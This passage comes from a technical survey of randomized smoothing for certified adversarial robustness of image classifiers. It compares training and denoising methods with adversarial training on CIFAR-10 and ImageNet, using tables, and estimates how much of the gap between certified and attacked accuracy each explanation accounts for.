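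If MACER can match SmoothAdv without any attack, a good base classifier doesn't need worst-case training pictures. Both methods also have a smaller advantage over noise training in a later comparison. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2025), Sun, Mao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise alone, using four noisy copies of each picture per step. It certified 50.0% of pictures at radius 0.5, seven points more than the classifier of Cohen and colleagues. Noise training could therefore have produced nearly half of the 15-point gain that Salman and colleagues reported.

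The table gives some of their results for σ = 0.25. CAT-RS is a 2023 method that uses different losses for easy and hard pictures. The last row shows a method that Sun and colleagues designed to concentrate on easy pictures.

| Training method | Clean | 0.5 | 0.75 | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 81.3% | 50.0% | 32.4% | 0.486 |
| MACER | 78.7% | 55.9% | 40.8% | 0.529 |
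| SmoothAdv | 73.4% | 57.0% | 47.5% | 0.544 |
| CAT-RS | 76.3% | 58.8% | 48.2% | 0.562 |
| Easy pictures | 76.6% | 59.3% | 48.3% | 0.564 |

MACER does worse than SmoothAdv here, but Zhai and colleagues found the opposite at radius 0.5. Differences of two or three points between training methods are probably too small to show which is better.

### How average certified radius favours easy pictures

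The last column of the table gives the mean certified radius over the test set, counting misclassified pictures as zero. Zhai and colleagues used this metric to rank classifiers across all radii. Sun and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using it because it depends too heavily on easy pictures.

The certified radius grows fastest when p_A is already close to 100%. Raising p_A from 99% to 99.9% for one image adds about 0.76σ to its radius. Raising it from 0% to 75% for another adds less, even though this corrects a wrong label, and raising it from 0% to 49% adds nothing.

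In an extreme case, the metric can rank a classifier that ignores its input above one that gets every picture right. The test set in this example has two equally common classes, and σ = 1. The first classifier always returns the same class, so it gets half of the pictures right, each with a unanimous vote. The second gets every picture right with p_A = 90%. With 100,000 samples, CERTIFY gives the first classifier a radius of about 3.8 on half of the pictures, for an average of 1.9, while the second averages less than 1.3. The ranking depends on the number of samples. Sun and colleagues calculated that the second classifier scores slightly higher with 100 samples (0.756 against 0.750) and slightly lower with 200.

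To test whether this had influenced real training methods, they compared how strongly easy pictures (those with p_A above one half) and hard ones affected the weights. At σ = 0.5, the average gradient from an easy picture was 0.45 times as large as that from a hard one under noise training, 1.00 times under SmoothAdv, and 4.28 times under CAT-RS. MACER favours easy pictures by design, because its radius term applies only to those the classifier already labels correctly.

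Sun and colleagues then tried to reproduce the field's progress by neglecting hard pictures on purpose. They made three changes to noise training:

1. After a warm-up period, discard every training picture whose p_A is below a threshold, keeping the total number of training steps the same.
2. Use the remaining pictures more often the larger their estimated certified radius.
3. When the network labels a noisy copy correctly, search for a noise pattern of the same length that makes it fail, and train on that instead.

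On CIFAR-10, the resulting classifiers had a higher average certified radius than every other method in the comparison at all three noise levels. On ImageNet, the same changes achieved 85% to 97% of the best existing method's improvement over noise training.

Discarding hard pictures was enough to raise the average certified radius from 0.534 to 0.665 at σ = 1.0, though clean accuracy fell from 51.5% to 46.8%. At σ = 0.25, it raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 50.0% to 53.7% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. Concentrating on easy pictures can therefore be worthwhile, at least for a defender who cares about one radius.

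Much of the apparent progress in average certified radius therefore comes from shifting training effort towards easy images. Sun and colleagues found ten papers at major conferences from 2020 to 2024 that customised the base classifier and claimed a state-of-the-art result. Seven of them based the claim on average certified radius without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

Certified accuracy at a fixed radius doesn't have this flaw, because each picture counts once however far its certificate extends beyond that radius. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, or the whole distribution of p_A, and they acknowledge real progress at large radii. The table also shows progress at radius 0.5, though noise training still has the highest clean accuracy.

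### Removing the noise before classifying

A larger improvement came from removing noise from the input and leaving the classifier unchanged. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) placed a denoiser, a network that estimates the original picture from a noisy one, in front of an ordinary pretrained classifier. The two networks together count as the base classifier, so the certificate still applies. With denoisers trained for the purpose, this method certified 41% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 33% of ImageNet pictures at radius 0.5, fewer than Cohen and colleagues certified with noise-trained classifiers.

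Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser. A diffusion model learns to recover pictures from copies with many different amounts of noise, each corresponding to a numbered time step. At step t, the noisy copy is

√α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε

where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 and α_t falls from one towards zero as t increases. Smoothing adds noise without shrinking the picture, so the two kinds of noisy picture have to be matched:

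1. Find the time step at which (1 − α_t)/α_t = σ². These diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1, which doubles all distances, so the usual σ of 0.25 becomes 0.5 and the right step has α_t = 0.8.
2. Add the smoothing noise to the picture and multiply the result by √α_t. It now has the same form as the diffusion model's training pictures at that step.
3. Run the diffusion model once to estimate the clean picture.
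4. Give the estimate to an off-the-shelf classifier and record its answer as one vote.
5. Repeat with fresh noise (100,000 times for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet) and compute the certified radius as usual.

Diffusion models normally generate pictures over many steps, adding a little fresh noise after each estimate of the clean picture. Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers were more accurate on a single estimate than on the output of the full process. With σ = 1.0, the single estimate was blurry but mostly faithful, while the full process added false, sharp details that could change what the picture showed. The fresh noise seems to be the cause, since a multi-step method that adds none gave higher accuracy than the single estimate. But that method ran the diffusion model 35 times for each noisy copy, which takes a lot of compute when certification needs thousands of copies.

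Carlini and colleagues also investigated why a diffusion model works better than a denoiser trained for one noise level. They trained several denoisers on CIFAR-10 and measured a classifier's accuracy on the denoised images at σ = 0.5. Accuracy was 60.1% with a denoiser trained only at that level, 68.1% with one trained on three noise levels, and 72.3% with one trained on the full range used for diffusion models. So training on other noise levels helps even when the denoiser will be used at only one.

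The table gives their results at an L2 radius of 0.5, all with σ = 0.25. The parameter counts are for the denoiser and the classifier, in millions. Fine-tuning means training the classifier a little further on denoised images.

| Dataset | Classifier | Parameters | Outside data | Clean | Certified at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 50 + 36 | no | 83.8% | 55.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10, fine-tuned | 50 + 36 | no | 85.9% | 63.8% |
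| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 50 + 87 | yes | 88.1% | 63.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, fine-tuned | 50 + 87 | yes | 91.2% | 65.5% |
| ImageNet | BEiT (large) | 552 + 305 | yes | 82.8% | 71.1% |

The ImageNet figure was 14 points above the previous best. It comes from 1,000 test images, so its margin of error is about 2.8 points.

SmoothAdv and denoising raise certified accuracy in different ways. SmoothAdv raised the share of correctly labelled CIFAR-10 pictures that could be certified to 77% at a radius of 0.5. The best denoised classifier, which was trained without any attacks, has a lower share, 72%, but labels 91% of clean pictures correctly, compared with about 74% for SmoothAdv. Most of its advantage therefore comes from recovering accuracy lost to the noise, the problem described in the third explanation.

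The advantage disappears when the noise is heavy, because even a single estimate then contains invented details. On ImageNet at radius 3.0, Carlini and colleagues certified 13.1% of images, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method they list.

### Results since 2022

Denoised pictures still differ from the clean ones that off-the-shelf classifiers were trained on. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) addresses this by fine-tuning the classifier on denoised pictures, using its confidence to identify and exclude those with invented content. The paper claims the best certified accuracy of any denoised smoothing method at every L2 radius on benchmarks including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so Carlini and colleagues' figures are probably no longer the best. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) works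 on the same mismatch.

Other results from 2025 at radius 0.5 are lower, including the 59.3% that Sun and colleagues reported on CIFAR-10 and the fixed-noise results published with Dual Randomized Smoothing (57.0% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on ImageNet). The 81.1% reported in 2026 for Laplace-bridged smoothing doesn't count because it isn't a valid lower bound.

With the 65.5% of Carlini and colleagues as C, the visible gap on CIFAR-10 is about 19 points instead of 42.

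## How much of the gap each explanation accounts for

To separate the four explanations, researchers would have to train an adversarially trained classifier and a smoothed one on the same images with similar networks, attack both with an L2 budget of 0.5, and certify the smoothed one. This would give the adversarially trained classifier's accuracy under attack (A), and the smoothed classifier's accuracy under attack (E) and certified accuracy (C). None of the five closest studies does all of this.

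### Tests of both defences

Salman and colleagues ran the most suitable attack, SmoothAdv with 20 steps and 128 noisy copies per gradient. They attacked 110-layer CIFAR-10 classifiers, with 100,000 votes per prediction. They didn't attack an adversarially trained network without smoothing, so their results don't include A, that network's accuracy under attack. They plotted E, the smoothed classifier's accuracy under attack, but didn't tabulate it. For Cohen and colleagues' classifiers, E was lower than the certified accuracy of the newer SmoothAdv-trained classifiers, which is 58% at radius 0.5.

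Maho and colleagues attacked both kinds of model, including an adversarially trained 50-layer network for ImageNet. But their attackers couldn't see the network, and they measured the average length of the perturbations needed, which can't be converted into A or E. If nine of ten pictures need a perturbation of length 0.4 and the other needs 20, the average is 2.36, but accuracy under attack at 0.5 is only 10%.

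*KAN-Robust-Bench* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2026) compared the defences on three Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which learn their activation functions instead of using fixed ones. Under 50 steps of PGD at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the adversarially trained networks kept between 38% and 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the smoothed ones between 12% and 35%. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, one smoothed network matched its adversarially trained counterpart. The test favoured adversarial training, which had used the same perturbations. However, the attacks on the smoothed networks may have favoured smoothing, because they followed the base network's gradients and even the adaptive version averaged only three samples.

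The L2 results are harder to interpret. They come from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest successful perturbation and has no fixed limit on its size. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 21% to 31% with adversarial training, 21% to 26% with smoothing, and 25% to 28% with no defence. One undefended network kept 72% accuracy on SVHN. Such an attack should fool an undefended network almost every time, so the attack was probably failing.

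C can't be calculated from the certificates in the same benchmark either, because the reported radii are too large. With σ = 0.25 and 64 votes, CERTIFY can't return a radius above 0.32 at the usual failure probability of 0.1%. Meymani and Razavi-Far report mean radii of 0.46 to 1.18 on CIFAR-10, and the largest would be impossible even with 100,000 votes.

Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, ran L-infinity attacks on four sets of medical images. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, Lyu and colleagues' adaptive smoothing scored only 0.7 to 1.7 points below adversarial training, less than the variation between training runs. But if the attack didn't average its gradients over enough noise samples, the smoothed classifier's measured accuracy would be too high. The paper's main description of its PGD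 attack on the same images gives 20 steps and five restarts but no number of noise samples.

In the fifth study, *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2021), Nandy, Saha and colleagues certified several kinds of CIFAR-10 classifier, all with the same 18-layer architecture. They state that smoothing greatly lowers accuracy under attack, but they cite earlier work for this and report no attacks of their own.

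| Study | Smoothed classifier | Attack | A at L2 0.5 | E at L2 0.5 | C at L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues, noise training | CIFAR-10, σ from 0.12 to 1.0 | SmoothAdv | missing | below 58% | 43% |
| Salman and colleagues, SmoothAdv training | CIFAR-10, σ from 0.12 to 1.0 | SmoothAdv | missing | at least 58% | 58% |
| Maho and colleagues | ImageNet, σ from 0.05 to 0.25 | black-box, 2,000 queries | missing | missing | not tabulated |
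| Meymani and Razavi-Far | CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | L-infinity PGD; L2 without a budget | missing | missing | not usable |
| Dhar and colleagues | CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | L-infinity only | missing | missing | 57%, disputed below |
| Nandy and colleagues, noise training | CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | none | missing | missing | 40% |

There is therefore little direct evidence that smoothing does worse under L2 attacks. The L-infinity results mostly favour adversarial training, though not always by much. Meymani and Razavi-Far also cite a 2024 study of traffic signs by Ibrahum and colleagues, in which smoothing was often the stronger defence.

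### A decomposition for CIFAR-10

The missing value of A has to come from elsewhere. The best L2 entry on RobustBench from 2019 scores 69%, and like Cohen and colleagues' classifiers it used no extra training pictures. Combining that score with the results of Salman and colleagues gives

- A − C = 69 − 43 = 26 points
- A − E > 69 − 58 = 11 points
- E − C < 58 − 43 = 15 points

At least 11 points of the 26-point gap come from a difference in accuracy under attack, and at most 15 come from uncertainty about the smoothed classifiers' robust accuracy.

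The comparison is inexact because the networks and the attacks differ. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 has more than ten times as many parameters as the smoothed 110-layer network, which may have raised A. But a larger network doesn't seem to help noise training much. Nandy and colleagues' 18-layer network has several times as many parameters as the 110-layer one, and it certified 40% with σ = 0.5, compared with 43% for Cohen and colleagues. A stronger attack on the smoothed classifiers would make the 11-point difference larger.

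Salman and colleagues' own classifiers, also from 2019, have a C of 58%, which reduces the visible gap to 11 points. Their E is at least 58% and can't exceed their clean accuracy, which was about 74% for a similar classifier. A − E could therefore be anywhere from −5 to 11 points, so adversarial training may have had no advantage.

A newer pair of models is better matched on data, because neither used real pictures from outside CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues used a diffusion model to generate training pictures, and Carlini and colleagues used one to remove noise. Wang's adversarially trained network has 267 million parameters, while Carlini's smoothed classifier has 86 million, including its denoiser.

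| Pair | A | E | C | A − C | A − E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, smoothed classifier trained on noise | 69% | 43% to 58% | 43% | 26 | 11 to 26 |
| 2019, smoothed classifier trained with SmoothAdv | 69% | 58% to about 74% | 58% | 11 | −5 to 11 |
| 2022–2023, denoised classifier | 85% | 64% to 86% | 64% | 21 | −1 to 21 |

An attack adapted to Carlini and colleagues' classifier would do more to settle the question than another improvement in certification. Each attack step would have to run the diffusion model and the classifier on many noisy copies of an image and compute gradients through both. This would take a lot of compute, but it only has to be done for a sample of images.

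### Dividing the 42 points

Smoothing looks worst when the current leader's 85% is compared with Cohen and colleagues' 43%, a gap of 42 points. Replacing their classifier with Carlini and colleagues' fine-tuned one closes 21 of those points without changing the theorem. About half of the gap therefore came from weak base classifiers, as the third and fourth explanations predict.

This half of the gap is difficult to divide between the explanations. At σ = 0.25, the newer classifier labels 86% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 77% for the older one, and it certifies 74% of its correctly labeled pictures at radius 0.5, compared with 55%. If the gain is split between these two changes, about 6 points come from the additional correct labels and 16 from stronger votes. But noise weakens votes as well as causing errors, so training doesn't account for all 16 points.

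Nandy and colleagues' results isolate the effect of the training method better, because the architecture and noise level stay the same. With σ = 0.5, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 40% with noise training to 50% with SmoothAdv. This suggests that the training target accounts for roughly 10 percentage points, although better-tuned noise training might recover some of them.

The other 21 points are the sum of A − E and E − C for the newer pair. The 2019 results allow a rough guess at the split. Cohen and colleagues' classifier with σ = 0.25 labelled 77% of clean pictures correctly and certified 42%, so 35% were correct but uncertified. Its accuracy under attack was below 58%, so the attack succeeded on at least 19 of those 35 points, or more than half.

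Such pictures make up 22 percentage points for Carlini and colleagues' classifier. If attacks succeeded on the same share, E would be at most 74%. At least 11 of the remaining 21 points would then be a difference under attack, and at most 10 would come from the first two explanations, which both concern the difference between a proof and an attack. This estimate extrapolates from a much weaker classifier, so the true split could be quite different.

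On this estimate, the noise would account for most of the accuracy gap under attack. The leading adversarially trained network is about 10 points more accurate than the smoothed classifier on clean images, and attacks would lower the accuracy of both by similar amounts, 11 points for the adversarially trained network and about 12 for the smoothed classifier.

### Can one model have both properties?

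If the training target were the only obstacle, an adversarially trained network might also make a good base classifier. Nandy and colleagues traced much of the failure of such networks under large random noise to batch normalisation, in which a network rescales its internal signals using means and variances stored during training. Heavy noise changes the signals, so the stored values no longer fit. Their repair leaves the trained weights alone:

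1. Add noise at the chosen σ to a batch of clean pictures.
2. Run the batch through a copy of the network and replace the stored means and variances with those of the noisy batch.
3. Freeze the copy and use it as the base classifier in CERTIFY.

The adjustment raised the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained with an L2 budget of 1.0 from 21% to 65% on pictures with noise of σ = 0.5. The same network was 82% accurate on clean pictures before the adjustment. An undefended network improved only from 11% to 22%, so adversarial training had already taught the first network features that survive noise.

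The table gives certified results for the 18-layer networks, all with σ fixed at 0.5.

| Base classifier | Accuracy at radius 0 | Certified at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise training | 62.1% | 40.4% |
| SmoothAdv, training budget 0.5 | 67.2% | 49.7% |
| Adversarial training, budget 0.5, adapted | 63.8% | 33.8% |
| Adversarial training, budget 1.0, adapted | 66.1% | 46.2% |
| Adversarial training, budget 1.5, adapted | 63.7% | 49.2% |

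With a large enough training budget, a network adversarially trained without Gaussian noise certifies about as many images as one trained with SmoothAdv. This weakens the claim that the two defences need fundamentally different networks. But a network adversarially trained at the benchmark's budget does worse at certification than one trained with noise, so the best settings for the leaderboard aren't the best for certification.

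Nandy and colleagues claim that their method adds certificates without reducing accuracy under attack. This is true only because the label comes from the original network, while the certificate covers the majority vote of the adapted copy. Suppose both classify a picture as a cat, and the vote has a certified radius of 0.5. An attacker might find a perturbation of length 0.3 that makes the original network classify it as a dog. The user would then receive the wrong label, even though the vote would still be "cat", as certified.

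If the label came from the vote instead, the certificate would apply, but accuracy on clean pictures would fall from 82% to 66% for the network trained with a budget of 1.0. Nobody has measured how the vote performs under attack. A and C therefore belong to different classifiers, and E is missing.

Their higher figures also rely on Auto-Noise, a procedure that tries eight noise levels on each image, using 1,000 noisy copies per level, and certifies with whichever gives the largest radius. This raises the reported certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 46.2% to 64.5% for the same network. But the standard smoothing theorem doesn't hold when the noise level σ depends on the input, so the 64.5% is not a valid certified accuracy.

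Dhar and colleagues try to combine the properties inside the network. Their design, HyCAS, replaces each convolutional layer with three parallel streams. Each stream applies an operation that can't increase the distance between two inputs, multiplies the result by a random mask with values from 0 to 1, and adds the masked copy to the unmasked result. One of their certificates relies on the whole network being 2-Lipschitz, meaning it at most doubles distances. If it is, no perturbation smaller than a quarter of the difference between the two highest average scores would change the label.

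That proof fails when several blocks follow one another. If the operation leaves its input unchanged and every mask value is 1, one block doubles its input and two blocks quadruple it. Dhar and colleagues write that one kind of block can double the constant for the whole network. Ten such blocks could raise the constant to 1,024, and the radius would have to be 512 times smaller.

With σ = 0.25, HyCAS has a reported certified accuracy of 56.7% at radius 0.5 and 8.5% at radius 2.0. Ordinary smoothing with 100,000 samples can't certify beyond radius 0.95 at that noise level, so the result at radius 2.0 is valid only if it rests on a different proof. The result at radius 0.5 is possible with ordinary smoothing, but it is lower than Carlini and colleagues' 63.8%.

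HyCAS also lacks a shared test for certified robustness and robustness under attack. Its certificates cover L2 perturbations, while the reported attacks use L-infinity budgets. The certificates also apply to a vote or an average over the network's internal randomness. A single run with freshly drawn masks is a different function, so attacking single runs wouldn't test the certified classifier.

### A comparison with convex relaxations

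Convex relaxations, another family of certified methods, show how the gap divides among the explanations when the certificate is nearly exact. They replace the set of outputs that permitted perturbations can produce with a larger, simpler set. If the correct class scores highest everywhere in the larger set, the image is robust. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, tracks only a lower and an upper bound on each unit's value.

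Interval bounds can include outputs that no perturbation produces. Suppose two units both equal x, which can vary between −0.1 and 0.1, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but interval arithmetic treats the units separately and returns a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Certified training penalises the network for the whole range, including the impossible outputs, and this reduces its accuracy.

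De Bartolomeis and colleagues (2023) compared this kind of training with adversarial training in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*. On most tasks, certified training gave higher error on both clean and attacked images, for L2 as well as L-infinity perturbations. Meymani and Razavi-Far saw the same ordering in their L-infinity tests on CIFAR-10, where networks trained with interval bounds kept 9% to 16% accuracy under PGD. Their comparison exaggerates the difference, though, because the certified training used perturbations half as large as the attack's.

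The five-layer verifiable network on RobustBench comes from this family. The visible gap between it and the L-infinity leader is 41.5 points, of which 41.1 are a difference in accuracy under attack. Much of that difference comes from the leader's size and training data. Almost none of the gap arises because the certificate understates the network's robustness.

The cause that De Bartolomeis and colleagues studied doesn't directly apply to smoothing. Noise training uses actual noisy images, and the worst-case half-space is used only after training, to compute the certificate. A loose relaxation during training changes the network itself, whereas a loose smoothing certificate lowers C but leaves the classifier and its E unchanged. MACER is a partial exception because it includes the certified radius in its training loss. For most smoothed classifiers, the accuracy lost to get a proof comes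 from the noise.
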